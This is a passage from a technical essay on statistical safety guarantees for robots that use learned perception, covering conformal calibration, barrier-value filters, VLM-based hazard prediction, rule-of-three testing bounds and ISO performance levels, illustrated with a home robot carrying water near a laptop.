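In 100 random simulated scenarios at the highest obstacle density, the filter succeeded in 86% for a robot with limited turning and 70% for one with limited acceleration. It outperformed every method tested against it, but the other trials ended in a collision or with no permissible command. The software checks the backup manoeuvre only at selected instants, so the proof doesn't fully cover the software. In a hardware test, another robot emerged from behind a wall. The robot using an ordinary barrier filter reacted too late and collided, while the one using the new filter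 steered away before the other robot came into view.

New information about a visible hazard can cause the same failure. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, simulated a robot that replans its whole route past three pedestrians at each of 20 steps. With the earlier method of Lindemann and colleagues, the target was clear at the start, but two steps later an updated prediction region covered it and the planner had no solution.

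Stamouli and colleagues keep the old regions as well as the new ones. They calibrate all the regions together, so with at least 90% probability, each pedestrian is inside every region predicted for a given moment. The robot needs to avoid only the overlap of those regions. The overlap can shrink but never grow, so a plan that was permissible at the start stays permissible. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed within all their regions.

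In a scene that doesn't change, a constraint extractor would have the same property if it dropped every candidate that fails the threshold even once, because no constraint could appear after the first answer. Remembering every candidate has the opposite effect, because a false constraint can appear at any second, when the glass is already inside the space it forbids. Neither rule helps if somebody slides the laptop under the glass.

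### From sampled errors to continuous safety

An answer that is correct when the camera takes a picture can be out of date before the next picture. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) shows how to extend a guarantee from sampled moments to the whole interval between them. In its setting, the obstacles are known, but the robot has to estimate its own state $x$ from incomplete, noisy measurements.

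They start with whole-episode calibration on recorded runs. If $\hat x$ is the estimate and $t_0,\dots,t_N$ are the sampling times, the score of a run is

$$S=\max_i \|x(t_i)-\hat x(t_i)\|.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a new run's error is then within the calibrated radius $q$ at every sampling time.

Between samples, the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ can grow. Suppose its rate of change never exceeds $L\|\varepsilon\|+w$, where $L$ limits how strongly an error feeds on itself and $w$ limits the growth from noise and disturbances. By Grönwall's inequality, which turns a bound on a growth rate into a bound on the quantity itself, the error at time $t$ after sample $t_i$ is at most

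$$r(t)=q\,e^{L(t-t_i)}+\frac{w}{L}\left(e^{L(t-t_i)}-1\right).$$

If $L$ is zero, this becomes $q+w(t-t_i)$. The radius returns to $q$ at each new sample.

The filter can't evaluate the safety function $h$ at the true state, so it uses the lowest value that $h$ could have given the possible error:

$$\ell(\hat x,t)=\min_{\|\varepsilon\|\le r(t)} h(\hat x+\varepsilon).$$

For an obstacle, this amounts to enlarging it by $r(t)$. If $\ell$ is non-negative and the error is within its radius, the true state is safe.

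The robot also needs to be able to keep $\ell$ non-negative until the end of the run at time $T$. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore compute a *barrier-value function*,

$$B(\hat x,t)=\min_{d}\max_u\min_{s\in[t,T]} e^{k(s-t)}\,\ell(\hat x(s),s).$$

Here $u$ ranges over the commands the robot can physically carry out, and $d$ over the ways disturbances to the estimate can respond. $B$ is non-negative exactly where the robot can keep $\ell$ non-negative for the rest of the run despite the worst disturbances. A candidate for $B$ taken from geometry doesn't guarantee that the robot can do this.

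The filter then enforces $\dot B\ge -kB$ against every allowed disturbance. If $B$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, as in the ordinary barrier argument. $B$ can't exceed the current $\ell$, because the minimum over future times includes the present. Therefore

$$h(x(t))\;\ge\;\ell(\hat x(t),t)\;\ge\;B(\hat x(t),t)\;\ge\;0$$

at every moment, as long as the sampled errors stay within $q$. The robot is thus safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

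In Jahanshahi and Chen's example, a simulated vehicle steers between round obstacles for five seconds using noisy position measurements. With 500 recorded runs and a target of 95%, the radius $q$ is 0.0742. The error can grow by 0.0146 per second, so growth between samples 0.02 seconds apart adds only 0.0003 to the radius. With samples one second apart and the same $q$, it would add about a fifth of $q$. More than 95% of the test runs were safe, which Jahanshahi and Chen attribute to the cautious worst-case assumptions.

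The guarantee depends on valid growth limits and on calibration runs that resemble deployment. The runs were recorded with the filter on, and the calibration was repeated until the radius settled, though in this example the commands cancel out of the estimation error. The guarantee also requires a computation on a grid over all the state variables. The vehicle has four, but an arm with seven joints has fourteen, far too many for an ordinary grid. Outside the region where $B$ is non-negative, the program may have no solution. Designers often add a slack variable that lets the program violate the condition for a penalty, but Jahanshahi and Chen note that using any slack voids the guarantee.

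For the home robot, growing the forbidden column between samples could account for a laptop that somebody pushes across the table. If the laptop moves at no more than 10 cm/s, a one-second-old position can be wrong by 10 cm, so the column has to grow by that much before the next query. Cameras that track the laptop twenty times a second would reduce the growth to half a centimetre. But when somebody puts down a phone between queries, the list of constraints changes at once, and no growth rate describes that change. The glass can travel 3 cm before the next query, so a phone farther away than that is safe from water for that second.

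The filter has to run much faster than the queries. With $k=2$, it allows the glass to move towards the column at 10 cm/s from 5 cm away. If the arm held that command for a second, the glass would end up 5 cm inside the column. At 50 commands per second, each command covers at most 4% of the remaining distance to a straight edge.

The theorem takes $h$ as given, so it doesn't cover a missing laptop constraint. A designer could add a 5% probability of missing a constraint during an episode to a 5% probability of excessive estimation error, which bounds the probability of either at 10%. Alternatively, the designer could score each episode by the larger of the two errors after scaling, and one calibration at 5% would then cover both.

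### When the robot doesn't follow the model

The arm's overshoots contribute most to the example's risk, and improving the extractor can't prevent them. The filter calculates safe commands for a simplified model of the robot, and the real robot may not carry them out exactly. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, for instance, the filter treats a four-legged robot as a point with limited acceleration. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the legs and body will follow the commands closely enough.

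The designer can treat tracking error like estimation error by recording the arm's largest deviation from its commanded path in each episode and enlarging the column by a conformal bound on that deviation. Ninety-nine episodes are enough for a finite bound at 1%, and nobody has to label images if the arm's own sensors measure the deviation accurately. The episodes must be recorded with the deployed filter running, because its sudden stops and detours may cause larger deviations than the original controller's commands.

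### Misses that do no harm

The 20% assumed for $\lambda$ would be right if, for example, each episode with a miss had exactly one miss, at a random second, and the glass spent 12 of the 60 seconds close enough to the laptop for a miss to cause a spill.

But misses may not be random. If the arm blocks the camera's view while it reaches across the table, most misses could fall in those 12 seconds, and $\lambda$ could be close to 100%. Long runs of misses also make it more likely that at least one falls in the dangerous period. A designer therefore can't calculate $\lambda$ from only the time spent near the laptop.

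Dixit and colleagues observed both harmful and harmless misses when they tested two versions of a walking robot's obstacle detector in 30 arrangements of real chairs. The version calibrated on the average over robot positions classified some occupied space as free in every trial, but the robot hit a chair in only half of them. A bound that treats every miss as a collision would have put the collision rate at up to 100%, twice the observed rate. With the detector calibrated on the worst position in each room, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, against a target of 85%.

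The proportion of misses that cause harm also depends on the scene. In one set of simulations, Dixit and colleagues placed a single chair directly between the robot and its goal. The detector calibrated on the worst position reached 85% safety, but the uncalibrated detector and the one calibrated on averages did not. A $\lambda$ measured in rooms with chairs along the walls would have been misleading for this scene.

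Their composition theorem uses $\lambda=1$ and $\varphi=0$. It bounds the collision rate by the misdetection rate, provided the planner is always safe when the map is correct, but the bound doesn't get tighter when some misses are harmless.

Calibration can allow for some missed constraints that wouldn't have affected the robot's motion. Suppose the designer records episodes with all the true constraints enforced. For each query, software checks whether leaving out the laptop constraint would have changed any command before the next query. If not, that query gets a score of zero. The episode's worst score then comes only from queries where the constraint mattered, so the threshold is usually lower and the lists are shorter. As with ordinary whole-episode calibration, an unnecessary constraint may change the robot's route so that the recordings no longer represent it, and the designer has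 to add the probability of that happening.

### Predictive Semantic Safety

In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim and colleagues get a new forecast from a VLM every second, calibrate over whole episodes, and use a filter that preserves an escape route. They simulated a four-legged robot facing a ceiling lamp that comes loose, a stack of blocks knocked over by a rolling ball, and a row of falling dominoes.

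For the lamp, the VLM interprets recent images and measured motion and estimates a range of times when the lamp might detach. The program tries up to 17 detachment times within that range and calculates where the lamp would be over the next eight seconds. For the blocks and dominoes, the VLM directly predicts five positions over the next 2.5 seconds.

Calibration used 1,000 complete trajectories and a miss probability of 5%. Each position error is divided by the largest training error at the same prediction time, and a missing forecast counts as an infinite error. A trajectory's score is the largest of these scaled errors across all objects, observation times and future times. The threshold is the 951st-lowest score. The filter surrounds each predicted position with a margin for position error, plus allowances for the object's size and the uncertain detachment time.

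With probability at least 95%, every listed object then stays inside its predicted region at all the selected times.

The filter uses braking as its backup manoeuvre and changes the navigation command as little as possible while ensuring that the robot can brake without entering a predicted region. It accepts a new forecast only if the robot can still brake safely under it and the whole program has a solution. Otherwise, it keeps using the old forecast while that remains valid. If no forecast is valid, the robot makes an emergency response with no safety guarantee. In one run with the loose lamp, the robot started braking 2.9 seconds before the lamp detached. With prediction switched off, it walked underneath and was hit.

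The main test had 30 physical cases, some without a hazard, and five starting poses for each case, which gave 150 episodes per method. An episode counted as safe if the robot didn't collide with anything, even if it stopped and never reached its goal.

| Method | Safe episodes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter with conformal margin | 149 | 99.3% |
| Predictive filter without conformal margin | 148 | 98.7% |
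| Backup filter using current geometry only | 65 | 43.3% |
| OmniVLA, a learned navigation policy | 56 | 37.3% |
| Plain barrier filter using current geometry only | 20% of 150, or 30 | 20.0% |

Predicting the hazards helped. The filter that used the same braking manoeuvre but only current geometry had 84 fewer safe episodes than the full system. It received exact measurements from the simulator, but it added a falling object to its map only once the object's lowest point had fallen to 55 cm above the floor, by which time it was often too late to brake.

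The test can't show what the conformal margin adds. One episode was unsafe with it and two without it. If both versions had a true failure rate of 1% and their results were independent, their counts would still differ about three quarters of the time. If the true failure rates were 0.67% and 1.33%, a standard statistical test would need about 3,500 independent episodes per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five poses of each physical case also share the same hazard, so 150 episodes contain less information than 150 separate cases. Kim and colleagues account for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

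The 99.3% figure doesn't confirm the 95% coverage guarantee either, and Kim and colleagues keep the two separate. Coverage fails whenever a block lands outside its predicted region, even if the robot is safely across the room. The robot can also collide while every block is inside its region, if its legs don't follow the braking command. The version without the margin had no coverage guarantee and still avoided collisions in 98.7% of episodes.

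Calibration keeps $m$ at or below 5% for the selected times, but nothing bounds $\varphi$. The guarantee also requires a list of hazardous objects, each with a maximum size, fixed in advance, so a "miss" here means a wrong forecast for a known object. The home robot's extractor, by contrast, has to discover that the laptop belongs on the list.

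## How small an unsafe-motion probability can data support?

A 5% bound on the episode miss probability, like the bound on the per-query miss rate, holds only on average over calibration sets. If the recorded kitchens happened to be easy, the robot's threshold is too low for every task until someone recalibrates it.

### How far one calibration set can be off

Assume that the recorded episodes are independent draws from one population and that no two scores are equal. Replace each score by the share of all possible episodes that score lower. These shares follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, however good or bad the extractor is. The share that belongs to the threshold is the true coverage $C$, the probability that a new episode contains no miss. Since the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores, $C$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

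$$C \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the proof and the variance of $C$, which is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$ for a target miss probability of $\alpha$. With 19 episodes and a 5% target, $C$ is the largest of 19 uniform numbers, so it is below 90% with probability $0.9^{19}$, the 13.5% mentioned earlier. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation of $C$ is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true miss probability usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the term "bad calibration" for a set whose coverage is far below the target, and calculates how often such sets occur from the lower tail of the Beta distribution.

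If a threshold happens to be too low, every task that uses it is more likely to have a miss. With a threshold set from 19 episodes, an average of five of the next hundred tasks will have a miss. If each task independently had a 5% chance of a miss, the probability that more than ten tasks have one would be 1%. Sharing a threshold from 19 episodes raises that probability to 13%. If a manufacturer installs one threshold in 10,000 robots and it is too low, the risk of a miss rises in all of them.

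To guard against an unlucky set, the designer can raise the threshold. Let $j$ be the number of calibration scores that remain above it. The true miss probability exceeds $\alpha$ only if at most $j$ of the $n$ scores came from the worst $\alpha$ of the population, which has probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The designer picks the largest $j$ for which this sum is at most $\beta$, say 5%. The miss probability is then at most $\alpha$ with 95% confidence over calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead starts from the desired confidence and uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration examples are needed.

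| Recorded episodes | Scores above the ordinary 5% threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that the true miss probability exceeds 10% | Scores above the threshold for 95% confidence in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.8 points | 13.5% | Not possible |
| 59 | 2 | 2.8 points | 5.7% | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2.2 points | 2.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.7 points | Practically 0 | 38 |

With 1,000 episodes the correction costs little. It amounts to ordinary calibration with a target of 3.9% instead of 5%.

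The Beta distribution requires independent episodes, a stronger condition than the exchangeability required for the ordinary guarantee. A designer who records 1,000 episodes in 20 homes, 50 in each, may therefore have far less information than the table suggests. If an episode's score depended only on the home, the threshold would be the score of the worst home, and the standard deviation of its coverage in new homes would be 4.5 percentage points instead of 0.7.

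### Testing the whole filtered robot

The four positions all start from misses and need further estimates to reach the probability of a spill. A designer could instead run the complete robot with its filter on and count the episodes in which water passes over the laptop. This count includes episodes made unsafe by missed or late constraints, conflicts between constraints, and overshooting arms. It requires someone to judge whether each episode was safe, but not to label the true constraints in every image.

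Suppose $k$ of $N$ independent episodes are unsafe. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe-motion probability is at most the value $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \beta.$$

If the true probability were any higher, $k$ or fewer unsafe episodes would occur with probability below $\beta$. The calibration correction uses the same sum, because counting unsafe episodes means counting scores above a threshold. Here the safety boundary fixes that threshold in advance.

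With no unsafe episodes, the equation reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N=\beta$. For small $\varepsilon$ the solution is close to $\ln(1/\beta)/N$. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, the bound at 95% confidence is about $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. It takes 59 episodes without a spill to support a 5% bound, 299 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With one spill, the 5% bound takes 93 episodes. Raising the confidence adds fewer episodes than lowering the bound does. At 99.999% confidence the bound is about $11.5/N$, so the same bound takes about four times as many episodes as at 95%. The designer has to fix $N$ beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would invalidate the bound.

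*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* uses this approach for a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Five neural networks, trained from different random starting weights, each estimate how safe the car can remain, and each has its own learned safe controller. Conformal prediction with 10,000 calibration states sets a margin for how much each network overestimates safety. When all five estimates indicate that the next state is unsafe after their margins are subtracted, the most optimistic network's controller takes over. This switching can cause a shift in the data, so a second stage runs complete trajectories with the finished filter and counts failures.

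In 50 trials, the car violated a constraint in 46% of runs without a filter and in 4% with the ensemble. The individual networks ranged from 2% to 22%. The paper's text describes the ensemble as matching its best member, but the results table gives 4% for the ensemble (two failures) and 2% for that network (one failure). Fifty trials are too few to tell these rates apart. The 95% upper bounds on the violation probability are 12.1% for the ensemble and 9.1% for the network. The network's bound is too low because it ignores that the network was picked as the best of five after the test. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the five networks raises that bound to about 12.6%.

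The worst of the five networks is a good reason to test the whole system. It had the largest conformal margin, so it should have been the most cautious. The study suggests that the large margin made its safe controller take over far from any danger, in situations that were rare in the controller's training. The coverage guarantee for the margin would not have revealed this problem.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, ran a much larger test. A simulated car meets a person crossing the road, on foot or on a Segway, towards one of nine possible destinations. The car updates its belief about the person from their movements, and its belief-space filter stops guarding against movements that fit only the unlikely hypotheses. The person's policy was trained adversarially and learned to move in ways that keep the car uncertain. In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe in 94.3%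 with this filter and 77.7% with a filter that ignored beliefs, and it completed its task in 99.8% and 37.6%, respectively.

Hu then simulated 20,000 ten-second runs, starting from states that the filter rated as safe by some margin. The car failed in 438 of them. The binomial bound certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with a one in 100,000 chance that the test was misleadingly good. In 475 runs the person did something that the car's belief had ruled out, and 338 of those runs were unsafe. About 0.5% of the other runs were unsafe.

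Hu therefore trained a classifier, on a million separately simulated starts, to predict when the car's inference would fail. In a test, it rejected 4.67% of starting states. In 20,000 new runs from accepted states, the car failed 107 times, which certifies 99.21%. In rejected states, the car has to hand control to the driver or switch to a backup filter, and the 99.21% doesn't cover what happens then. The home robot could similarly decline to carry water when the sun falls on the table, as long as the designer fixes the rule for declining before the test.

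### What a direct test leaves out

Hu's guarantee covers one simulated adversarial opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, but this is a judgement from experience. A test of the home robot would likewise cover only the tested version of the robot and the kitchens, glasses and routes that the designer sampled. If the manufacturer updates the extractor or fits a heavier gripper, the count starts again from zero. Separate bounds are easier to maintain. After replacing the arm's motors, the designer could measure overshoot again and keep the calibrated miss probability, provided that the new motors don't change what the camera sees.

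A count of spills also doesn't show what caused them. Hu could trace 338 failures to wrong inference because the simulator recorded every movement the person made. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to go through the logs to find out whether the extractor omitted the laptop or the arm overshot. After each repair, the designer needs new episodes for a fair test, because the repair was made to fit the old ones.

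Testing also doesn't provide a way to choose a setting, whereas calibration can be used to find the threshold that meets a 5% target. A sensible procedure would calibrate on one set of episodes and test the finished robot on another. Testing outside a simulator is slow, because 20,000 one-minute tasks take two weeks of continuous operation.

### From tasks to hours

For a robot that performs 20 tasks a day, an episode miss probability of 5% means one task with a miss per day on average. If a fifth of these episodes end in unsafe motion, as assumed earlier, the robot spills water on the laptop about once every five days from misses alone. An owner who would accept one spill in ten years needs a probability of one in 73,000 per task. To support that figure by direct testing with 95% confidence, the robot must complete about 219,000 tasks without a failure.

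Industrial safety standards limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping when somebody opens a gate. The current edition measures their reliability as the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The standard grades safety functions into performance levels from a to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the rate for each level, and level d, for example, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

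ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, specifies which level each function needs. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition largely replaced a blanket requirement of level d with a list of default levels. A protective stop and a reduced-speed limit need level d, an emergency stop needs level c, and very weak robots usually need only level b. Designers can deviate from these defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the list as informative, but the contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning binding. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, mentions another option, with a limit of 0.443 failures per million hours.

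None of these limits legally applies to the home robot. The first part of the robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and household products. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. ISO 13849-1 also deals with systematic failures, such as errors in specification or implementation, through separate requirements. An extractor that never recognises a certain laptop is more like a systematic failure than a worn-out relay. The hourly limits are still a useful measure of what engineers expect from a function that people rely on for safety.

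At 60 one-minute tasks an hour, an episode miss probability of 5% means three affected tasks an hour, which is three million times the limit for level d. To meet that limit, the miss probability per task would have to be below one in 60 million, so just getting a finite conformal threshold would require about 60 million recorded episodes. The required hours of operation don't depend on task length.

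| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Recorded hours for a finite conformal threshold | Test hours without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10 per million | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 3 per million | 333,000 | 1 million |
| d | 1 per million | 1 million | 3 million |
| e | 0.1 per million | 10 million | 30 million |

One robot would need 114 years of continuous operation to record a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in six weeks, so the recording might be feasible for a large manufacturer. But at one query per second, people would have to label 3.6 billion images. With the minimum number of episodes, one wrong label could also make the filter enforce every candidate.

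Engineers usually calculate such rates from the reliability of components, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the arrangement of redundant channels, rather than by counting failures of complete machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) provides Markov models for this calculation. When subsystems all have to work, engineers add their hourly rates, as DGUV describes, by the same logic as the union bound. An extractor with three misses an hour would contribute far more to that sum than any other subsystem.

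### One layer among several

The filter doesn't have to reach one in 60 million alone if there are other protections. For example, the glass could have a lid, the owner could close the laptop, and a separate monitor could limit the arm's speed. If the filter fails in 5% of tasks, all the other protections can fail in at most one in three million of those tasks to meet the limit for level d. Three other protections that each fail about 0.7% of the time would be enough if all the failures were independent.

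The correct calculation for two layers is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{filter fails})\times P(\text{second layer fails}\mid\text{filter fails}),$$

and the reply replaces the last factor with the second layer's ordinary failure rate. This is valid if the second layer is no more likely to fail in tasks where the filter has failed than in other tasks. It is enough for the layers to be independent in this sense, but different hardware or different suppliers don't guarantee it.

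A shared camera or shared lighting can make the independence assumption badly wrong. For example, two camera-based layers might each fail in 0.1% of tasks in 90% of kitchens and in 9.1% of tasks in the other 10%, which are sunny. Each layer then fails in 1% of tasks overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of tasks. The true figure is 0.083%, about eight times as high, even if the layers fail independently within each kitchen. For this reason, ISO 13849-1 separately requires measures against common-cause failures.

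A speed limiter can work without detecting the laptop. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed as a mandatory function for industrial robots, with a maximum of 25 cm/s, and a designer could set it lower. A limiter of that quality, set to 3 cm/s, would also support the barrier-function argument, which assumed that the arm never moves faster than that. But a limiter only allows more time for the extractor's next correct answer, so it doesn't help in a kitchen where the extractor never recognises the laptop.

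A lid would help when the filter fails. To show that the lid fails in at most 1% of those tasks, the designer has to observe 299 filter failures without the lid failing. If the filter fails in 5% of tasks, that takes about 6,000 tasks, as many as testing the combined failure rate of 0.05% directly. Testing the layers separately therefore saves no testing if the designer waits for filter failures to occur naturally.

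The designer could save time by switching off the laptop constraint and watching the lid in 299 tasks. The result then holds only if the lid fails no more often during real misses than during staged ones. If an overfull glass both causes reflections that lead to extractor errors and makes the lid leak, a test with normally filled glasses would not reveal the connection.
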